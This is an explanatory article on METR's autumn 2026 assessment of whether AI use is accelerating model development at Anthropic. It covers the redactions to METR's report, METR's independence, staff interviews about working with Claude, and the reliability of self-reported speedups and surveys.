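# How Anthropic's researchers use Claude in AI development, according to METR's 2026 interviews

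## What METR examined at Anthropic and what it was allowed to publish

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Its researchers use Claude in their work, which includes building the next Claude. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied whether this was speeding the company up. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the gain. But Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so how much weight the findings deserve depends a good deal on what METR saw and how far readers can trust METR.

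AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI models better by finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. Acceleration is the ratio of a company's current rate of model improvement to its earlier rate, so a company with an acceleration of 2 makes the same progress in six months that used to take it a year. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to, and how much of any change came from AI rather than from more hardware or staff.

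The answer has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities and includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and the change must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, judges from the public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

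### How a company makes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The first stage of making one is pretraining. Engineers run an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each batch a training program adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is not yet very good at carrying out a job.

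Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader, which may be an automatic test or another model, scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because RL depends on a grader that can tell good work from bad, it suits well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that software or a language model can grade. METR's estimate of doubled progress covers only such tasks.

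Researchers run many experiments during both stages. They rarely try a new idea, such as a different mixture of training text or a stricter grader, on the largest model first, because a failed run at that size is very expensive. They test it at a small scale, and if it helps, they try it again at a larger one. They also run evaluations throughout, mostly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring.

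People pick the ideas and decide what the results mean. Computing power, or compute, goes partly to training the models (training compute) and partly to testing research ideas (experiment compute). Every step involves code, and coding is where AI has taken over the most visible share of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents write and edit whole files. An agent is a model that uses tools to take many actions in a row, such as running code, to complete a task. The company says agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

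A model can improve because the company used more compute to train it or because the company's methods got better, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a company trains its new model with four times the compute of the last one, using new methods that need half as much compute to reach the same performance. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods and eight times the compute. Researchers call the gain from better methods algorithmic progress. An outsider who has only the benchmark scores cannot separate it from the effect of more compute. Help from AI should show up mostly in the methods, so METR needed Anthropic's internal records to say anything about the cause of an acceleration.

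### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. That is roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with the three weeks one METR staff member spent earlier in the year testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents.

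The team held about fifteen interviews. These can show how researchers use Claude and where they think the work gets stuck, but they can't give a reliable average for a company, so METR had to rely more on the records for quantitative evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successors), quotes METR's list of those records: metrics on pretraining and on RL, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds staffing data and employee surveys. Headcount and compute are both useful here because a company that increases either quickly may speed up without any help from AI.

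In its Risk Reports, Anthropic describes the dangers it sees in its models and argues for how serious they are. METR (2026) had already reviewed the February report's argument about automated R&D in May and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's survey on model use. They also thought the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage of automation.

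METR was allowed to read the private version of the August edition, which was more specific than the public one about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two versions don't contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic did. In its *Review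 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of the private data concerned internal models, which Anthropic's staff can use and the public cannot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that AI companies often use a new model in their own R&D before they release it. In its assessment, METR calls Anthropic's internal models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Brinsa explains that METR dated each unreleased model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that it could go on the same timeline as the released ones. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from the public models alone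 for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but the internal models make that argument hard to sustain.

According to Brinsa, METR relied on interviews and company records for the acceleration assessment, and neither asked for nor got hands-on use of the unreleased models. On that account, METR's evidence about those models consists of scores and metrics that Anthropic supplied. METR could question the researchers who produced a number, but could not rerun the test. Other accounts are compatible with this, though they could give the impression that METR had more access. On 15 October, in the tenth week of the assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six people, with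 company equipment and desks. Lorica writes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, which might suggest that it had some.

Even so, METR got far more access than evaluators usually do. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Another METR review from the same autumn followed the ordinary arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Anthropic could veto its publication, but redacted nothing.

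### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred, state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, and freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR opened its report by telling readers that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

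METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published text also lacks figures for individual stages of model training, so readers cannot tell whether pretraining or RL sped up more, or which of the two AI helped more.

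These are large gaps. Algorithmic progress is close to the thing in question, since better research should produce it. The public instead gets a trend in benchmark scores, which also reflect compute and how closely a developer tunes its models to the tests. Details of bottlenecks would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration can continue. Lorica writes that METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the analysis behind that finding.

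METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what to make of it. The evidence persuaded most of the team, though not everyone, as Brinsa notes. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR's own description is more cautious, and the redacted evidence is not proof.

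Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post on X, which Brinsa cites from the Associated Press. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. But he said that the missing details had commercial value, and that rival developers could learn from them how to speed up their own research. METR recorded the company's rationale without endorsing it, and complained that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

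McCandlish's argument should be taken more seriously than the usual case for corporate secrecy. Competitors would act on an estimate of which methods saved the most compute, or an account of what is holding a leading lab back. People who worry that AI progress is going too fast should not want that information published either. But the same argument applies to nearly all the evidence that bears on the question, and it will apply to more of it as the research gets faster and the details more valuable. Outsiders also can't tell whether a redaction protects a method or only spares the company embarrassment.

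In its October announcement, Anthropic answered that evaluators can stand in for the public by seeing what the company cannot publish, such as compute and training information, and sharing evidence and reasoned conclusions. In this case, the conclusions were published, but much of the evidence was withheld. Some weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made the general objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. People who never see a company's books can rely on an accountant's signature because accountants broadly agree on how to read the books. No such agreement exists on how to measure research acceleration, and competent people given the same records might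 well reach different numbers. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions in order to get a report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version.

Few people, even within METR, can confirm the unpublished evidence. In February, METR (2026) described a confidentiality policy with six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved have access to information about non-public models, and they refer to these models only by codename. Cotra, a colleague of the team, did not see the unredacted report.

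### How independent METR was

Because the assessment depends so heavily on the judgment of a few people, their ties to Anthropic matter. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does use significant quantities of free tokens from AI companies (tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for the use of a model). Anthropic supplied tokens for this assessment too, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis. These tokens were a benefit to METR, though a modest one compared with the value of the access itself.

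One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. The review is a reasonable safeguard for calculations, but a weaker one for an overall judgment that a few people formed in discussion. Still, turning down the offer removed the most obvious motive for pleasing the company.

METR still has a reason to be polite to AI companies, because it depends on them for access. It noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. Its public complaint about the redactions and its unfavourable review in May are some evidence that it resists this pressure. METR may also be biased towards finding acceleration, since a finding of none would have made its work look less urgent. It exists to warn the public if developers are on track to lose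 control of AI, and tracking recursive self-improvement is among the projects for which it raised about $71 million in 2026. However, Mowshowitz points out that METR's people had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic also had some say over which questions METR could pursue. The original plan included a check of how the company divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The estimate of how fast capabilities are improving does not depend on it, but the check would have helped show whether safety research was getting the resources to keep pace, which METR could not verify.

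## What staff told METR about working with Claude

METR's interviewees mostly described Claude as an assistant. Brinsa writes that METR's account is mainly about AI helping people do research, although staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Bot Mutiny points out that METR does not claim AI is improving itself without human involvement.

When Claude assists with research, it does parts of a project, such as coding an experiment, while a person sets the direction and judges the result. Claude makes an autonomous contribution when it produces a useful research result without a person steering the steps. How long Claude works unattended doesn't determine which it is. An agent that spends all night running a test is still assisting if a researcher designed the test and decides in the morning what the result means. So METR's description is compatible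 with Anthropic's reports of agents that work for hours.

The most specific interview remark that Brinsa relates is about turning an idea into working code. Anthropic's published account is the best guide to some other steps of research, but the company wrote it for the public, and it isn't interview testimony.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that near-duplicate web pages are wasting compute in pretraining. This example is invented, but its steps are ordinary.

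A researcher first has to decide that a question deserves more attention than the others. One of METR's interviewees described ideas that people had but did not get round to trying, so at least that team was not short of them. It is unclear whether Claude now supplies some of these ideas. Calling Claude an assistant doesn't settle this, since an assistant can propose an idea that a person then picks.

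The researcher then designs the experiment. They might train two small models on the same amount of text, one with the copies removed, and they have to choose how small the models can be while still giving results that are informative about large ones. A bad choice wastes the work that follows. Claude could be checking the arithmetic or drafting the whole plan, and it isn't clear which from the interviewees' remarks about skipped ideas and hiring.

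Then somebody has to write a program that finds the copies, change the software that feeds text to the model, and prepare a script that launches both runs. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so people didn't run some experiments, and that with help from AI they now test far more ideas. This fits Anthropic's description, in which Claude writes much of the code while engineers direct and review it. Review matters because faulty machine learning code often runs without any error message. If the program removes the wrong pages, the model still trains, only slightly worse, and the researcher may conclude that a good idea failed.

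Running the experiment means starting jobs on a large cluster of chips, watching them, and restarting the ones that crash. Anthropic says this step changed in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself, and that its models began to work unattended for longer stretches in 2026. An agent that can restart crashed jobs overnight saves people work, but it doesn't shorten the training itself. Brinsa similarly notes that researchers may need only an afternoon to prepare an experiment and then have to wait for the training run.

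Suppose the model trained without the copies scores slightly better. Scores also vary slightly between training runs that differ only in their random starting points, so the researcher has to work out whether the gap is larger than that variation and whether anything else differed between the runs. METR's visit offers an indirect hint about how much of this interpretation people still do. Anthropic had researchers explain the internal numbers to the evaluators, and much of the evidence still seemed ambiguous to METR. But explaining metrics to visitors is a special case, and the same researchers may well ask Claude first when they interpret results in their own work.

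After that, someone decides whether to repeat the test at a larger scale, try a variation or drop the idea. Brinsa, a commentator rather than an interviewee, thinks this can be harder than getting a clean answer from the experiment. METR's finding that Claude makes no highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training supports this view to some extent. METR could hardly have found this if Claude were reliably making and carrying out such decisions there.

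All of these steps depend on infrastructure, such as the systems that spread a training run over thousands of chips, save its progress and grade attempts during RL. Much of this is conventional engineering with tests that pass or fail, so Claude should be good at it. Improving a tool that every researcher uses can also be worth far more than one quick experiment. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work Claude does. A company-wide count of code doesn't separate infrastructure from experiments, and Anthropic had METR remove the details of bottlenecks, which could have shown whether infrastructure was holding researchers back.

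### Why researchers try more ideas

The researcher who spoke of skipped ideas was describing how Claude leads people to run experiments they would not otherwise have run, in addition to speeding up the coding for those they would have run anyway.

An idea is worth testing when its chance of working, multiplied by the value of a success, exceeds the value of the time spent testing it. Say a success is worth sixty days of a researcher's time. If a test takes two days, the idea needs at least a one in 30 chance of working. If Claude cuts that to half a day, one in 120 is enough, and many unlikely ideas become worth trying.

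How much this helps depends on how well researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones in advance, a skill people in the field call research taste. A researcher with twenty working days might have forty ideas, ten with a 10 per cent chance of working and thirty with a 2 per cent chance. If each idea takes two days to test, a researcher with perfect taste would test the best ten and could expect one success. If each takes half a day, the researcher can test all forty, but running four times as many experiments raises the expected number of successes by only 60 per cent, to 1.6.

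A researcher with no taste, who used to pick ten of the forty at random, could expect 0.4 successes before and can also expect 1.6 now, a fourfold gain. Being able to run more experiments partly makes up for a lack of good judgment about what to try.

Anthropic's researchers presumably judge ideas well, so the ones they used to skip were probably worse on average than the ones they tried. But even very good researchers are often wrong about which ideas will work, so some of the skipped ideas were probably valuable. Trying "far more ideas", as the interviewee put it, could therefore bring a modest gain or a large one. Brinsa points out that ten quick experiments can still yield nothing worth keeping.

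More experiments also produce more false alarms. Suppose a useless idea has a one in 20 chance of looking like an improvement in a small, noisy test. In the example of the researcher with perfect taste, ten experiments would produce about 0.45 false successes and one real success. Forty would produce about 1.9 false successes and 1.6 real ones, so most of the apparent discoveries would be wrong. Researchers can identify the false ones by repeating the tests or running them at a larger scale, but that takes compute, and someone has to judge the results. This work is likely to take up some of the time that Claude saves on coding.

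The interviewee was probably talking about experiments on small models or short tests. People skipped these ideas because of a day or two of labour, and if the runs had also needed a lot of compute, quicker coding would hardly have changed the decision. Cotra notes that researchers need compute as well as labour to test their ideas. For an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a week, saving two days of coding reduces the total cost only slightly. Claude's help should therefore let researchers test more ideas mostly at small scale, and the promising ones will still compete for the same large runs.

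### The "signs of life"

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

In October 2026, Anthropic apparently could not hand Claude one of the central problems of making a better model and expect it to produce a major advance. This finding does not rule out Claude making small improvements to important parts of training by itself, or contributing a great deal to a major advance while a researcher steers.

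In machine learning, a method shows signs of life when it first does noticeably better than nothing. The phrase implies no particular success rate. One useful result in fifty attempts could fairly count as a sign of life, but if a researcher had to read all fifty to find it, the researcher would still be doing most of the judging. An agent that succeeded every other time would need much less supervision. An outsider can't infer much from the word "soon" without knowing which of these is closer to what the staff had seen, or in which parts of training they had seen it.

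The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI R&D and estimated that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the research will be about as easy to hand over as the part Claude already does, which there is some reason to doubt. The most specific testimony concerns coding, which a researcher can often check by running the code, whereas it may take months to find out whether someone chose the right research direction. Still, the people who described signs of life had seen internal work that outsiders have not, and it made them think that more autonomous research was close. Their view deserves some weight, although employees' forecasts about their own company's product call for some caution.

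METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration but found that AI made no major autonomous contributions to the core of training. If both judgments are right, ordinary research assistance accounts for most of AI's effect.

Anthropic had used a different test in its February Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, so the risk of this or any less capable Anthropic model automating R&D was very low. METR objected that research can speed up well before AI fully automates it. The story of the skipped ideas illustrates this objection, because nothing in it requires Claude to be able to replace anyone.

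### Disagreement about the cause

Brinsa reports that another interviewee named hiring as probably the biggest factor behind the speedup, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote on X that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The remark about hiring is worth taking seriously, partly because people who make Claude have little obvious reason to play down its usefulness. But growth in staff does not by itself explain an acceleration, because Anthropic was already adding people in the earlier period and their work contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Hiring could account for the change only if the company expanded its research staff unusually fast or found unusually good people.

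Cotra is sceptical for two reasons. In Cotra's model, the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, and AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra also doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired, because ten people working together produce less than ten times what one person would produce alone. The second argument seems stronger, because the first is based on an assumption about Anthropic's hiring rather than a measurement of it.

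The interviewee and METR may disagree less than it appears. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and hiring could well have been one of them. The interviewee may have had that period in mind, or one team that had grown a lot. The credit also can't be divided cleanly if hiring and AI help each other. For example, a new employee who can ask Claude how the company's code works might become useful in weeks instead of months, and that person's work would then be due to both.

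It's not surprising that the staff disagree, since each of them sees only part of the company and can't compare it with a version of Anthropic that doesn't use Claude. Someone who mostly writes code could give a very different answer from someone whose experiments are usually held up by a lack of available chips. The informal Slack polls, in which staff estimated their personal speedup, don't settle the disagreement, because a researcher can know that coding has become quicker without knowing why the company's models are improving.

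### How far the interviews can be trusted

METR spoke to about as many people as Anthropic had surveyed for the February Risk Report, which was 16 staff members. According to METR, Anthropic based its conclusion about automated R&D primarily on that survey because its models already scored too near the top of most of its autonomy tests for the tests to be informative. METR gave the survey little weight in its May review, partly because its own earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. (Calibrated respondents who report working twice as fast do, on average, work twice as fast.) A critic could reasonably ask why METR's roughly fifteen interviews should count for more.

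METR did not base its conclusion on staff accounts, and it could ask follow-up questions and compare what people said with the company's records. Some accounts are also easier to trust than others. Researchers who say that people skipped certain experiments, and why, are recalling decisions that colleagues can confirm or dispute. They may misremember how they used to work, but they don't have to estimate something they never observed. A claim that AI makes someone several times faster is harder to trust because that person has to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it.

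One credible account is enough to show that something happens at Anthropic, but not how often. Even if one in ten of the company's researchers had seen Claude carry a project through on its own, a random sample of fifteen would have had about a one in five chance of including none of them. METR probably did not pick its interviewees at random. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it describes them as "relevant staff", which suggests that it wanted people who knew about particular parts of the work. That is a sensible way to find out how a company makes its models, but counting the interviewees' opinions reveals almost nothing about how common those opinions are at the company. For example, the one person who credited hiring could have been alone in that view or shared it with half the company.

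The timing may also have affected what people were willing to tell METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public, and that during the assessment its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. An employee who owned shares might have wanted the company to look fast, while another might have preferred a modest estimate because a doubling caused by AI would cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The disagreement over AI's share at least gives no sign that the staff were all repeating an official position.

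The experience of Anthropic's researchers may not apply elsewhere, because they work with internal models that outsiders cannot use and have much more compute. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, loosely estimated that AI companies use 10,000 times as much compute to run their own AIs as ordinary users have. A university researcher with a public version of Claude might also find that ideas no longer take two days to code, but have no chips to test them on. OpenAI and Google have their own chips and internal models, but METR's interviews at Anthropic can't establish whether researchers at those companies have changed how they work in the same way.

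Anthropic could check the account of the skipped ideas against its own logs. If researchers are trying far more ideas, each person should have run more small experiments than before coding agents arrived. The share of those experiments that led to a change in the next model would partly indicate how good the extra ideas were.

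## How much faster staff say Claude makes them

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Their average estimate for Claude Mythos 5, some months earlier, was roughly half that. METR cites the polls only as very loose evidence. Cotra also calls the 12-times figure an informal self-report, but notes that it is surprisingly close to a separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for the company's progress to double.

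A researcher who did their whole job 12 times faster would finish a 40-hour week's work in three hours and 20 minutes. Anyone with four hours of meetings a week could not do that, even if Claude did everything else instantly. Many respondents therefore probably had something else in mind, such as the particular tasks they give to Claude, or all the extra things they now get done. Some may have guessed too high.

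The people who see a Slack poll and choose to answer it may well be the ones who use Claude the most. If 12 is an ordinary mean, a few very high answers could also account for much of it. For example, if nine people answer 5 and one answers 75, the mean is 12 but the median, or middle answer, is 5.

METR is also cautious because, in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

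### Anthropic's earlier surveys

Anthropic reported its staff's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Heavy users' median estimate was a 2x speedup, and their mean estimate was over 3x. According to METR (2026), fewer than 20 people answered. In November 2025, wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that these numbers were inflated. Wijk also complained that Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration in the near future.

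The survey behind the February 2026 Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 was no larger, with 16 respondents. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that researchers that month said Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times at the mean. But the Risk Report focused more on whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. No respondent thought it could, even with three months of improvements to its scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

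Besides its general objections to the survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Though this would hardly change an average, it could matter a good deal to an argument that depends on nobody having said yes, because the person who left the question blank might have said yes. Among other changes, METR recommended more granular answers, which could show Claude gradually taking over parts of a junior researcher's job.

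In March 2026, about 130 Anthropic staff answered a Slack poll about Claude Mythos Preview, and Todd gives the geometric mean of their answers as 4. (The geometric mean is the *n*th root of *n* answers multiplied together. A few very high answers distort it less than they distort the ordinary mean. For answers of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 5.) This solved the earlier problem of a small sample, but Todd points out that the poll was still informal and biased towards the people who use AI the most.

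Anthropic said that it took the result seriously and that it was "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what a fourfold gain would mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical employees who worked four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring, which would give them four times as long for meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much, and would have expected powerful AI far sooner if they were.

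Outside estimates from around that time were much lower. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that labour productivity had actually risen to around 1.6 times its previous level. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before the Mythos announcement, gives the same figure for the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from about 1.4 at the start of the year. These are informed guesses, as nobody had measured the speedup directly.

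Anthropic also discounted some of what its staff said. When it repeated the question about replacing an engineer, four respondents gave Mythos an even chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. The company said it suspected these numbers would fall with further discussion. It also did not assume that a fourfold speedup for an individual meant a fourfold speedup for the company. Even in August, with better models, its private central estimate of the company's speedup was just below twofold.

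The trend may still be more reliable than the level. If staff always overestimate by the same factor, the error cancels out in a comparison of two surveys. Todd calculates that if the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos continued, the reported speedup would grow about 16-fold a year. The rise from 4 in March to about 12 in October is slower, equivalent to six- to sevenfold growth a year, but still very fast.

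However, the surveys used different averages and probably different respondents, so some of the change may have nothing to do with Claude. The error may also grow as models improve, because of the kinds of work people include in their answers.

### Speed, value and extra work

People's estimates of how much faster AI makes them depend on which tasks they count. They can take the tasks they would have done without AI and work out how much less time those take now, or take the tasks they do with AI and work out how long those would have taken without it. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys start from the tasks they do now, and that this leads them to overestimate the gain, because people do more of the tasks that AI has made quick.

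The difference can be large. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding experiments and 20 hours reading, talking to colleagues and deciding what to do. If Claude makes the coding five times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, the same work takes 24 hours instead of 40, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

That leaves 16 hours free. The researcher spends six of them coding more experiments and ten building interactive dashboards for looking at data, a task Claude makes ten times faster. Without Claude, the new week's work would have taken 50 hours of coding, 100 hours on dashboards and 20 hours of everything else, or 170 hours in total. Doing it in 40 hours is a speedup of 4.25. The researcher could give either number in a survey without exaggerating.

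But nobody would have spent 100 hours building those dashboards by hand, because they weren't worth it. Suppose the old work produced one unit of value per hour, and that for each hour they would have taken by hand, the extra experiments produce half a unit and the dashboards a tenth. The new week then produces 65 units (40 from the old work, 15 from the extra experiments and 10 from the dashboards), compared with 40 in the old week. The researcher's output is worth about 1.6 times as much as before, although in a survey about speed the researcher could easily have reported working more than 4 times as fast.

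This error may grow because a better model makes more tasks quick to do, including many that were never worth doing by hand. When people add these tasks to their week, the time they would have needed without AI can rise much faster than the value of what they produce, so an average that goes from 4 to 12 could reflect a much smaller change in useful output.

The gain in value isn't always smaller than the gain in speed, though, because AI may let a researcher do something important that they couldn't do before. Asking about time is a poor way to measure this. If someone could never have written a piece of specialised chip code alone, it makes little sense to ask how many hours it would have taken them.

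### METR's survey of 349 workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked one question about speed and three about value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median answers to the value questions ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher, and thinks value is closer to what matters for AI R&D, which is how much more each employee contributes to progress.

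METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Finally, they estimated what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR designed this last question to roughly mirror the one about months, since anyone who would have needed two months should have produced about half the value in one, but the answers to the two questions differed meaningfully.

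METR was also surprised that answers to the question about copies were not clearly higher than the speedups people reported. Two people sharing a job have to coordinate, so replacing one person who has AI should take more copies than the speedup suggests. Many respondents may not have been thinking about the need to coordinate.

This suggests that most people have no exact figure in mind, and that a small change of wording can shift the result considerably. It doesn't mean they answered carelessly. Their answers to the various value questions were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 10 of its original 359 respondents for poor data. A single poll question at Anthropic can't show how much the wording affects the answers.

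Only seven people gave answers of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions, and METR reviewed their responses in detail. In two cases, it could see some of the finished work and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. In two others, it was somewhat suspicious because the respondents' descriptions did not match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

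Anthropic's later average of about 12 is above the level at which METR became suspicious. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR's questions were about value and its respondents did not have Anthropic's internal models from October. But it is a good reason not to treat 12 as a measure of value without other evidence.

METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group it studied. They might be better calibrated because they know about METR's earlier research on how people misjudge AI's effect, or that research might have made them too pessimistic. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they are better calibrated. If that is right, knowing about the bias lowers people's estimates, and Anthropic could try telling its staff about METR's findings before asking them to vote.

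METR also asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent claimed they would sacrifice 29 per cent of their salary for a month to avoid losing them, which suggests that the benefit is real and fairly large. But METR considers this weak evidence. Answers varied enormously, and some people named more than their whole estimated salary. Employees are also the wrong people to ask about the value of their output, because most of that value goes to their employer.

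The sample also has serious problems. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed responded. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People who find AI useful may have been more willing to complete a long survey about it, although METR paid about 70 per cent of respondents.

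METR recommends that companies tracking their own acceleration ask about value instead of speed, put the question to managers or productivity researchers, and use a large enough sample. Managers should give more grounded answers because they don't feel the pleasure of a task suddenly taking ten minutes and have to decide whether the company is getting its money's worth, though they may also know less about how the work gets done. METR would like companies to run similar surveys internally, and it wants to return to the same people over time to compare their predictions with what they later report.

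### When METR measured the time

A randomised trial can measure how long work takes without AI, so nobody has to imagine it. From February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they intended to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Yet on average they thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

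People in METR's 2026 survey may have made a similar mistake when they looked back. The median respondent said that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period when METR was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the slowdown measurement covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But the contrast gives some reason to doubt the respondents' estimate of 2 times for March 2026 and their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

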